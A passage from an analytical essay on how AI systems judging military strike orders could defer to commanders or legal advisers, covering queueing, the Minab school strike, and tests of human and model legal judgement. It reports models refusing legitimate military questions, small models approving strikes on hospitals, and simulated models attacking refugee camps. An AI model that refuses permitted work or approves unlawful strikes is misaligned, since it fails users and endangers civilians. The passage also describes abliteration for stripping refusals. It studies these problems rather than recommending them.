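Nguyen and colleagues used answers from real people and set upper and lower limits on each person's share of the work. On one set of tissue microscope images, three experts were right 87, 91 and 99 per cent of the time. Without limits, the system sent 46 per cent of all images to the best expert and was 97.4 per cent accurate. Sharing the deferred images about equally among the experts reduced this to 96.4 per cent. On another dataset, equal sharing raised accuracy, because the experts' accuracy differed between the training and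 test images and, without limits, the system relied too heavily on whoever did best in training.

### Orders that arrive one at a time

Choosing the best two of five orders requires seeing all five first, but orders usually arrive through the night. An adviser who needs 10 minutes per order can review six an hour. If eight arrive every hour, the backlog grows by two an hour. After eight hours, 16 orders are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait two hours and 40 minutes.

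Queues form even when the adviser has enough time on average to review every order. If orders arrive at random at an average rate of five an hour, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 25 minutes before each review starts. At 5.5 an hour, the average wait is 55 minutes. An army that staffs its legal office to match the average number of orders will therefore have long delays.

Suppose the 0.5 penalty for delay covers the ten minutes of the review itself, and each further ten minutes of waiting adds another 0.5. Deferring the barracks order has an expected loss of 1.31 if no orders are ahead of it. With one order ahead, the expected loss is 1.81, still below the 2.1 from refusing. With two ahead, it is 2.31, so the system should refuse, even though the order and the adviser are the same.

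Even this calculation leads to deferring too often, because it counts only the delay to the barracks order. Deferring that order also takes ten minutes of the adviser's time, which adds 0.5 to the loss for each order waiting behind it. With one order ahead, deferring gains only 0.29, so a single order behind makes deferring a net loss.

### A threshold that follows the queue

*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) develops a deferral rule that accounts for these delays. The paper models a social media platform that removes harmful posts. When a post arrives, the AI observes its type, such as text or video, but not whether the post is harmful. It immediately keeps or removes the post and decides whether to put it in a queue for human review. A reviewer who reaches the post reverses the AI's decision if it was wrong, but a wrong decision continues to do harm until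 then.

Let r be the expected loss per period from the AI's own decision on a post, and let ℓ be the post's lifetime, the number of periods people will view it for. If nobody reviews the post, the expected loss is rℓ. If a reviewer reaches it after d periods, the loss is about rd. Deferring more posts avoids the full loss rℓ on more of them, but lengthens the queue and so increases d.

Suppose one post arrives each period and the reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. The reviewer could handle half the posts, so an AI that defers nothing leaves that capacity unused. If the AI defers everything, the queue grows so long that the reviewer reaches posts only after people have stopped viewing them. Lykouris and Weng show that any fixed threshold for deferring can, in the worst case, do as badly as one of these extremes.

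Their algorithm, BACID, instead defers a post when

βrℓ ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and β is a constant. The reviewer then works on the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, oldest post first. Suppose there are two types of post, both with a lifetime of 200 periods, and β is 1/20. If r is 0.3 for one type, βrℓ is 3, so the AI defers such a post when no more than three of its type are waiting. If r is 0.05 for the other, βrℓ is 0.5, so the AI defers one only when none of its type is waiting.

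A larger β means more reviews and longer waits. To measure how well BACID balances the two, Lykouris and Weng compare it with an idealised planner who knows the arrival rates and staffing in advance, and whose chosen posts get reviewed without delay. The planner must stay within the reviewers' capacity over stretches of at most w periods. BACID's extra loss per period from posts that nobody reviews is at most w/β, and its loss from waiting is at most roughly proportional to Kβℓ, where K is the number of types and ℓ is now the longest lifetime. Setting β to 1/√(Kℓ) gives a total extra loss of at most a constant times

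w√(Kℓ) + K.

The extra loss from policies that defer everything or nothing can grow in proportion to ℓ. If posts stay relevant 100 times as long, that loss can become 100 times as large, while BACID's bound grows only about tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also proved that in some settings no policy from a broad class can avoid an extra loss that grows with √ℓ.

In a simulation where the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two, BACID's extra loss stayed close to zero, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse. One of the five adjusted to the expected arrivals and the current number of reviewers, so that information was not enough without a count of the cases actually waiting.

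A long queue can also stop the machine from learning. In another simulation, text posts filled the queue and no videos were reviewed. The AI therefore had no data showing that 95 per cent of videos were harmful, and kept them all. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue, which takes priority, for posts reviewed mainly so that the AI can learn from them. In a military system, routine orders could similarly fill the queue and leave the AI with no reviewed examples of a rare type of strike.

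The model fits strike orders imperfectly. It assumes that reviewers are always right, but an adviser who misses one unlawful order in five avoids only part of the loss. A designer could replace rℓ with the gain from deferring, but Lykouris and Weng's guarantee would not cover that version. What the system does while it waits also matters more for strikes than for content moderation, because a bombing, unlike the deletion of a post, can't be reversed. If a strike is only possible for the next 20 minutes and the adviser is 30 minutes behind, deferring has the same effect as refusing. The system should at least remove the order from the queue when it expires, so that the adviser doesn't spend ten minutes on it.

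### Hurried reviewers

Reviewers can also prevent a queue by working faster, but they may then make more errors. An adviser who receives eight orders an hour can keep up by spending seven and a half minutes on each instead of ten. No backlog appears, so a system that monitors only the length of the queue would keep deferring even if the error rate rose.

It is uncertain how quickly reviewers' errors increase with workload. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the average was 50. One case can't establish the rate, or even that the workload caused the error. When they compared equal and unequal sharing of the work, they assumed that the best expert would stay 99 per cent accurate while handling nearly half the images. They suggest tracking reviewers' recent accuracy and deferring less to those who are getting tired, but did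 not test this.

Suppose the adviser reviews all five orders in the time needed to review two carefully, and the miss rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent (an invented figure). The total expected loss is then 9.92, which is worse than the 9.38 from reviewing none. Carefully reviewing only two would reduce the loss to 7.45. A limit on the number of orders per hour therefore protects the quality of the reviews.

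### The pace of targeting in Iran

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications. After an attack, it can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

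The count works out at about 342 targets a day, or 14 an hour. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 57 hours of work a day, which eight advisers on eight-hour shifts could do. At an hour each, it would take 43 advisers. The average pace doesn't rule out legal review, but attacks come in bursts, and the count leaves out targets that commanders considered and rejected. Review capacity also can't grow as quickly as the list, because software can add targets in minutes and training another military lawyer takes years.

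Speed has military value. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and officials credited Maven with helping to stop Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. The penalty for delay in the calculations above therefore includes lost military advantage. But Klare also quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality" if people just rely on the machine.

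On the first day of the war, an American missile strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. As in the barracks example, the information was out of date. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a civilian building. Klare reports a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but says AI's role in the strike is unclear. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause.

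More time would have helped at Minab only if someone had used it to check something other than the map. A reviewer who spends an hour with the same outdated record may be no more accurate than one who spends a minute. A deferral system for strikes should therefore reserve enough time to read the file and to make a check that could change the answer, such as requesting a new image.

Witnesses raised a similar concern before Congress on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were warning of a risk and did not measure how often hurried approval lets an unlawful strike through. But their concern applies to any rule that only requires a person to approve each strike, because an overloaded reviewer can comply by checking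 less. An opponent could also benefit when reviewers are overloaded.

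## How well machines, commanders and legal advisers judge lawfulness

The barracks example uses invented miss rates. To measure real ones, an army would have to give its legal advisers orders it knew to be unlawful and count how many they approved. Hospitals can measure miss rates for mammograms because biopsies and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. Lawfulness has no such test, so researchers have instead mostly measured how much experts agree, how often trainee officers follow bad advice, and how language models answer questions about the law of war.

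### The missing true answer

Whether the barracks strike is lawful depends partly on who is in the building, which someone may later find out. It may also depend on whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive, and facts discovered later can't settle that.

The law also judges commanders on what they could have known at the time. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that the United States considers the duty to attack only military targets satisfied if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. A strike that kills families in a shelter may therefore count as lawful if the commander had good reason to think the building was still a barracks. A designer has to choose between training data that records what was actually in the building and data that records whether the decision was reasonable. The same commander could have a high miss rate by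 the first standard and a low one by the second. For a system that can take another picture, data on what was actually in the building is more useful, because part of the system's purpose is to catch mistakes that a reasonable commander would make.

The verdict of a panel of lawyers can substitute for a true answer, but the panel's errors distort the reviewer's measured error rate more than one might expect. Suppose that 30 of 100 orders like the barracks order are unlawful, and that the panel mislabels one in ten of the unlawful orders and one in ten of the lawful ones. It then labels 34 orders unlawful, of which 27 are unlawful and 7 are lawful. An adviser who never erred would approve those 7 lawful orders and so appear to miss 21 per cent of unlawful ones. The better reviewer in the barracks example, who really misses 20 per cent, would appear to miss 34 per cent if their errors were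 unrelated to the panel's. Shared errors can instead make an adviser look better than they are. An adviser who makes the same mistakes as the panel, perhaps because they learned the law from the same teachers, would appear to make none.

Later investigations are another substitute, but investigators can disagree too. *Law Wars* (Krebs, 2020) describes the death of Razan Al-Najjar, a Palestinian paramedic killed by Israeli fire during demonstrations at the Gaza border in 2018. Several Israeli and international investigations reached opposing legal conclusions, and the disputed points seemed to increase as more information came out.

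Investigators also know the outcome of the decision they are judging, although the law requires them to consider only the information available when the commander made it. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can do this. They gave written cases to lay people, legal experts and people with field experience, and found that knowing the outcome, especially harm to civilians, generally influenced judgements of whether the decision had been proper. Expertise reduced the effect somewhat. People who had made operational decisions may have been less prone to it than the legal experts, which is a possible drawback of having an army's lawyers supply the labels.

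*Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions* (1995) tested whether outcomes influence officers of the Israel Defense Forces more when norms conflict than when they are clear. This pattern appeared in only one measure, the action officers would choose themselves after learning what someone else had done and what resulted. If the pattern also holds for legal review, hindsight would most distort the labels for orders of doubtful lawfulness.

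Investigators usually look into a strike because people died in it. When a commander wrongly refuses a lawful order, there is no strike to investigate. Investigation records can therefore provide some evidence about misses but almost none about false alarms, and the barracks calculation requires both.

An army can avoid these problems by inventing cases with clear answers, but clear cases are easier to judge than doubtful ones. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for language models built this way. Several annotators independently checked some of the questions, and the researchers removed those on which the annotators disagreed. Removing them is sensible for an exam, but they were the questions most like a doubtful order. A reviewer's miss rate on the remaining questions will probably be lower than on real orders.

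### Experts who know the rule and disagree about the number

The best-known test of human experts concerns proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) asked people how much civilian harm would be acceptable in two wartime scenarios. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

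The academics and the officers understood the principle in the abstract, and their answers changed with the facts that ought to matter. Lay people did less well on this. But neither group of experts came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves on how many deaths were acceptable. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers, and in both groups the level of agreement differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans.

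This disagreement gives only a minimum for the average error rate. Suppose two officers judge the same 100 orders and disagree about 30 of them. If every order is either lawful or unlawful, exactly one officer is wrong each time they disagree. They therefore make at least 30 errors in 200 judgements, an average error rate of at least 15 per cent. The rate could be much higher, because they may both be wrong about orders on which they agree.

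Even the floor holds only if there is one right answer. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the problem as finding the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths, and said that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". If "excessive" leaves a range in which reasonable commanders may differ, two officers can give different answers without either being wrong.

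Deferral systems have a problem when commanders disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. If one commander accepts up to 10 for a certain target and another accepts up to 40, the first would refuse an order that would probably kill 20 and the second would approve it. Whether those civilians live would then depend on who is on duty. A system that learned a single error rate for "the commander" would average the two and describe neither accurately.

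Armies have partly dealt with this by setting a non-combatant casualty value, an expected civilian death toll above which a strike needs approval from higher up (Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*). In Afghanistan in 2008, a value of 35 reportedly sent urban strikes as high as the Secretary of Defense for approval. This simple deferral policy makes it predictable who will decide, but that person still has to judge whether 35 deaths are excessive.

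*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. That seems right for the question of how many deaths are too many, but less convincing for other questions a commander might ask, since the same experts did respond to the relevant facts. An adviser who can't give the right number may still notice that nobody has estimated how many civilians are in the building. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute similarly concludes that applying the proportionality rule should focus on the steps an army takes before an attack and its inquiries afterwards.

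Political ideology also helps to shape how much civilian harm people will accept in war, according to six studies reported in PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026). Thousands of participants in Israel and the United States read about a country defending itself and gave the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would accept. The researchers asked about morality, not law, so the result may not carry over to a lawyer applying a legal test. When *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* gave 331 lawyers and legal academics a case of targeted killing, their judgements of proportionality did respond to the legally relevant facts.

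The reviewer's task for the barracks order depends on which doubt matters. If soldiers' children are visiting a working barracks, the reviewer has to judge proportionality, on which experts disagree. If displaced families have taken over the building, the reviewer mainly needs to find out who lives there.

### Cadets who could check the answer

The best experiment on military users and AI advice used a task with a right answer, so no such disagreement arose. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to say whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They gave an answer, received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether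 the advice was right. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because they include trials where the advice was right. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong advice when given it, less than half the public's 18.2 per cent.

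Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. The cadets' figure is hard to interpret. They had 516 trials with AI advice, and by design the advice should have been right in about half of them, or 258. Rejecting correct advice in 44.4 per cent of all trials means 229 rejections, or nearly nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. The cadets probably did not reject good advice that often. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who kept an answer that was already right seems to have counted as rejecting the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's first answer.

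Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a clearer sign of good judgement. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but they could not test this. The cadets took part three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. They also scored 77 per cent in practice, while the public scored 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, so skill may not explain the difference. Other differences between a class of American cadets and young people from nine countries could explain it.

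Legal review resembles this task only in part. On the easier pictures, a cadet who doubted the AI could check the aircraft against a guide. A commander can similarly check fresh images of the barracks for children in the yard, but no guide shows whether 12 deaths are excessive. The harder rounds, in which one identifying feature was hidden and the cadets could not check the advice, are closer to a doubtful order, but the researchers left them out of this analysis. The experiment's measure of automation bias also covers only people who followed wrong advice, so it can't show whether cadets would have noticed a problem that the AI had failed to mention.

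Rejecting a machine's output can be deadly too. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

### Language models as students of the law

Language models do well when asked to identify the relevant rule. Johns and colleagues gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the American law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. Most models averaged between 81 and 95 per cent. One question was about what limits a strike on a valuable target that would probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer was that the harm must not be excessive and that the unit must take feasible precautions. A model can answer this correctly without being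 able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive, much as the academics and officers agreed on the principle but gave different numbers. Some questions did not involve force, such as one about a general's financial disclosure form.

Applying the rules is harder. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to write a plan of action as the commander. Specialists in military law wrote checklists for judging the plans, and three language models applied the checklists and voted. The table shows how often a model's plans complied with the law where a legal limit applied, and how often the model refused to take part.

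| Model | Lawful (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The bottom three are small models that can run on a laptop, and they matter because a drone or a forward post may have no link to a data centre. They became even worse when the researchers compressed them further to save memory, with Llama 3.2 3B falling from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. These models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects these places. An army could test a large model at headquarters, approve it, and then field a small one with a very different record.

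The leading models' violations were subtler, such as misjudging proportionality when several aims competed. Human experts disagree about proportionality, so some of these violations may only reflect a difference between the model's standard and the checklist's. The two top-scoring models were also two of the three judges, and they may have favoured their own plans.

Models that broke the law had usually failed to identify that a legal limit applied. Asking the five models that could reason step by step to do so before answering raised their share of lawful answers by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Making the barracks system list the legal limits on a strike before it assesses the order may therefore be an easy precaution.

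The models' handling of conflicting evidence is more worrying. The researchers replaced some of the facts in each scenario with contradictory reports from sources that seemed credible. When they did this to 40 per cent of the facts, the tactical quality of Claude Opus 4.6's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the same share of facts reduced it only to 0.74. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction instead of becoming cautious. The barracks order contains this kind of contradiction, between a database entry and images. A system that settled it arbitrarily would have no remaining doubt to make it defer to a human. However, the test measured tactics, and the researchers did not report how contradictions affected legal compliance.

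### Language models as judges of someone else's plan

Writing a lawful plan is a different task from recognising an unlawful one. The closest test of recognising unlawful plans is a small check that Li, Wang and colleagues ran on their own method. Five models judged 27 plans, and the researchers compared the verdicts with the consensus of human experts. Each model judged the plans twice, once with only its own knowledge of the law and once with the experts' checklist. The published rates imply that 13 of the plans were lawful and 14 unlawful, so errors on lawful plans can be separated from errors on unlawful ones.

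| Model | Misses out of 14, unaided | False alarms out of 13, unaided | Misses with checklist | False alarms with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Unaided, the models missed 37 per cent of the unlawful plans on average and raised false alarms on 20 per cent of the lawful ones. With the checklist, the rates fell to 16 and 6 per cent. A deferral calculation needs both rates, but these estimates are very rough. Four misses out of 14 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 8 to 58 per cent. The checklist may have helped partly by steering the models towards the particular views of the experts who set the standard. The researchers did not report how often individual experts disagreed with the consensus, so the test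 can't show whether an army should trust a legal adviser more than the model.

None of these scores measures whether a model's probabilities are calibrated. Newer models may make fewer errors, but an army would still need to test them.

### Refusing is not the same as judging

Some tests use refusals as a sign that a model respects the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 requests for help with clear violations, such as targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests. This is encouraging for manifestly unlawful orders, but a model that refuses every request, lawful or not, would have scored 100 per cent.

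Some models refuse many legitimate military questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote such questions, and one model refused 98.2 per cent of them. Johns and colleagues found far fewer refusals on their exam after removing violent content from the questions, but words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" still seemed to trigger refusals in some models. In Li, Wang and colleagues' scenarios, the three leading commercial models all refused cases drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence and legal dilemmas were comparable.

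This kind of refusal is a reaction to the subject of an order. It would block some lawful strikes and could still let an unlawful one through if the order was blandly worded. The barracks order names a building and a time, and nothing in it would trigger such a refusal.

Armies that want useful models will therefore be tempted to remove the refusals. The study that introduced the veterans' questions did this to a military version of an open OpenAI model using abliteration, which alters a model's internal numbers to suppress refusals. The share of questions the model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by a relative average of 2 per cent. Those results don't show whether the altered model would still refuse an order to shoot prisoners. An army that used the method would need to test that separately, with both lawful and unlawful orders.

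In refusal tests, the request itself also contains the violation. Drinkall instead examined what models choose when nobody asks them to break the law. In 90 simulated crises, three older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) each played six countries at once over 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions. Five were attacks on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. At least one such attack occurred in about a sixth of Gemini's runs, a third of GPT-4o's and two-thirds of Llama's.

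Those shares sound alarming partly because each run gave the models many chances to go wrong. Six countries, each with up to three actions a turn, could take 252 actions in a run, and Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes, or about 1.4 per cent of that maximum. But even a low rate of attacks on refugee camps is unacceptable. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a short test could make a model look safer than it would be in a long campaign.

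Drinkall acknowledges that half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and that no human players faced the same choices. The simulation can show that one model was more dangerous than another in the same game, but not that a human staff would have done better.

### The school at Minab

The strike on the girls' school in Minab, described earlier, is the closest real case to the barracks order. According to Just Security, the building had been fenced off from a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard between 2013 and 2016, its watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances had been opened and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. These changes and the blue and pink walls were visible in satellite images, and the school had had an online presence for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base, and officers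 at Central Command reportedly used that entry to prepare the strike without checking whether it was current.

American doctrine puts a judge advocate at each level of the targeting process to confirm that targets are lawful. Just Security argues that a legal review based on the same entry would not have caught the mistake. The lawyer could have applied every rule correctly and still approved an attack on a school. American forces reportedly made a similar mistake in 1999, when they relied on an outdated map and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

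Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. Early on, officials said an AI tool was an unlikely cause. Just Security raised the possibility that Palantir's Maven system, or something like it, had taken in the old entry and passed it on as though it had been analysed. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review, and Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarised its findings. Officials involved in the review named outdated imagery, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than the findings, in which AI is one of several causes.

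Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both statements would be true if an officer approved Maven's recommendation using the same record, but that approval would not have been an independent check.

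The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its inquiry. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

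Minab also shows how hard it is to label a case even when the central fact, that the building was a school, is beyond dispute. Just Security concludes that the failure to verify the target would itself be a breach of the law of war, but that such a mistake falls well short of a war crime unless someone knew what the building was. A United Nations mission, by contrast, found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A designer adding Minab to a set of training cases could safely record "civilian building" and "should not have been attacked", but a label for the commander's legal responsibility would be much less certain.

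The important number for a deferral policy is the reviewer's miss rate on orders like this one, given what the reviewer can see. A lawyer with an excellent general record would miss almost every order whose only fault was an outdated entry in a database that the lawyer also used. In the barracks example, if the reviewer missed all such orders, the expected loss from deferring would be 0.5 + 3.0 + 0.21 = 3.71. That is worse than refusing, at 2.1, and even worse than complying, at 3.0, because the review would add delay and a few false alarms without catching any of the faulty orders. If the same lawyer also received the new images and then missed only 20 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 1.31. An army that measured a single miss rate for its lawyers would average these two situations, and could defer the barracks order to someone who had no way of seeing the children.

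## Sending a doubtful order to a commander, a legal adviser or neither

A reviewer's miss rate depends on the order and on what the reviewer can see, so the barracks system has to decide which person to ask as well as whether to ask anyone. For some orders, neither a commander nor a legal adviser is worth asking. A commander can often answer within a minute and may have heard from troops near the building. A legal adviser knows more law but usually takes longer to reply and may object to lawful strikes.

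### What the doubt is about

An order may be doubtful because a fact is uncertain, because its legality is unclear, or because it may not be genuine. Each kind of doubt should go to a different person.

| What is in doubt | Barracks example | Whom to ask | What to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Displaced families may live in the building | Someone who can get new information, such as a commander with a drone nearby | The new images and the date of the database entry |
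| The law | Soldiers' children are visiting, and the expected deaths may be excessive | A legal adviser | The expected deaths, the military purpose and any alternatives, such as a later strike |
| Authenticity | The order came from an unfamiliar account | The commander named as the sender, over a separate channel | The text of the order and the time it arrived |

The doubt about the barracks order is mainly factual. A commander with a drone overhead could settle it in minutes, but a lawyer who can't request a new image would struggle to. Walker-Munro advises soldiers who receive a target report from an uncrewed system to check it against ground, aerial or satellite surveillance, and a two-year-old database entry should be checked the same way.

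If an order may be a forgery, the commander named as the sender is the best person to confirm that it is real, but may be the worst person to judge whether it is lawful. A system with a single "ask the commander" function would not separate these questions, and could treat confirmation that the commander sent the order as confirmation that it is lawful.

When an order is doubtful in several ways, it makes sense to settle authenticity first, then the facts, then the law. A legal opinion is unnecessary if the order is forged, and useless if it assumes that children only visit a building that is actually a shelter.

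The reviewer also needs to know exactly which questions the system could not settle. The experiments described earlier suggest that the system should leave out its own verdict and state that an unanswered question does not mean the order has been cleared.

### Two reviewers with different faults

Suppose the system can reach two people about the barracks order, a legal adviser and a commander who did not issue it. The order has a 30 per cent chance of being unlawful. As before, the loss is 10 for carrying out an unlawful order and 3 for refusing a lawful one. The two people's rates are invented.

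| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cost of delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 45% | 3% | 0.1 | 1.51 |
| Adviser | 15% | 15% | 0.5 | 1.27 |

The expected loss from asking the commander is 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.45 × 10 + 0.70 × 0.03 × 3 = 1.513. For the adviser, it is 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.15 × 10 + 0.70 × 0.15 × 3 = 1.265. Refusing has an expected loss of 2.1. The system should ask the adviser because that option has the lowest expected loss.

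On orders like this one, the commander is right 84 per cent of the time and the adviser 85 per cent, so accuracy alone gives an army little reason to prefer either. The adviser is the better choice because the commander's errors are mostly misses, which do more harm.

With other orders, the answer changes.

| Chance that the order is unlawful | Comply | Refuse | Ask the commander | Ask the adviser | Cheapest option |
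|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.94 | 0.28 | 0.97 | Comply |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.70 | 0.63 | 1.06 | Commander |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 1.27 | Adviser |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 1.20 | 2.84 | 1.58 | Refuse |

With these rates, the system should comply if the chance that the order is unlawful is below about 3 per cent and refuse if it is above about 51 per cent. Between those points, it should ask the commander if the chance is below about 23 per cent and the adviser if it is higher. The commander is the better choice in the lower range because the adviser's false alarms and slower reply outweigh the benefit of catching unlawful orders that the commander would miss.

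Delay can also reverse the choice. If the adviser's delay adds 1.0 instead of 0.5, the adviser's total rises to 1.77 and the system should ask the commander. In the queue example, where each ten minutes of waiting adds 0.5, one order ahead of the barracks is enough to reverse the choice.

### When the reviewer gave the order

The commander in that comparison had no stake in the order. A commander who issued it has either judged it lawful already or never considered whether it was, and may have relied on the same stale entry. If this commander would miss 80 per cent of unlawful orders like it, the expected loss is 2.56 from asking and 2.1 from refusing, so refusing is better. With the same delay and false-alarm rate, the issuing commander is worth asking only if the miss rate is below about 65 per cent.

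The 80 per cent figure depends on the commander learning little from the question. A commander who sees the washing line for the first time might cancel the strike at once, and most commanders would presumably want to know about it. The system should keep separate records for issuing commanders who received new evidence and those who were only asked to confirm the order.

The next commander up the chain is an obvious alternative, but may have approved the target list that the order came from. The reviewer needs to be someone who hasn't already committed to an answer, which is hard to judge from rank.

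A legal adviser seems more independent, but the American system limits what an adviser can do about an order that has already gone out. *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* (Maurer, 2025) describes a division commander who doubts that an order from higher headquarters is lawful. The division's senior lawyer contacts the lawyer at the headquarters above, who may contact the next one up, until the question reaches the legal adviser to whoever originated the order. If that adviser reviewed the order beforehand and the other lawyers broadly agree with it, the division's lawyer tries to settle the commander's doubts. If the adviser did not review the order, or now sees a problem, he or she advises the originator to change or withdraw it.

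Maurer argues that the division's lawyer can't simply advise the commander to disobey, because military lawyers owe their professional duties to the Defense Department, not to an individual commander, and a lawyer who helped someone disobey an order might be aiding a crime. Regulations also bar military defence lawyers from advising a service member until someone has formally begun action against that person.

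A machine could shorten this route by sending its question straight to the originator's legal adviser, but that adviser may be defending an earlier opinion. An adviser at another headquarters who had no part in the order would have less reason to defend it. The worry about aiding a crime seems weaker when the doubt comes from software, which can't commit one, but it would return if a human operator then refused to act.

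### Overruling the adviser, or asking both

The adviser's expected loss of 1.27 also assumes that the adviser's answer is final, but in most armies it is only advice. Suppose the issuing commander accepts every approval but overrules some of the objections, whether right or wrong. Every 10 per cent of objections overruled adds about 0.22 to the expected loss. If the commander overrules more than 11 per cent, the system would do better to ask the uninvolved commander, and above 37 per cent it would do better to refuse the order. An army that wants the benefit of a careful adviser therefore has to make the adviser's opinion binding for deferred orders, or at least measure how often commanders overrule it.

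Another option is to require approval from both the adviser and the uninvolved commander. If their errors are unrelated, the two together miss about 7 per cent of unlawful orders but raise false alarms on nearly 18 per cent of lawful ones. Including both delays, the expected loss is 1.17, slightly lower than with the adviser alone. But if the commander objects only to orders that the adviser would also have stopped, the expected loss rises to 1.37, which is worse than using the adviser alone, because the commander adds delay without catching any more unlawful orders.

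### The dismissals of 2025

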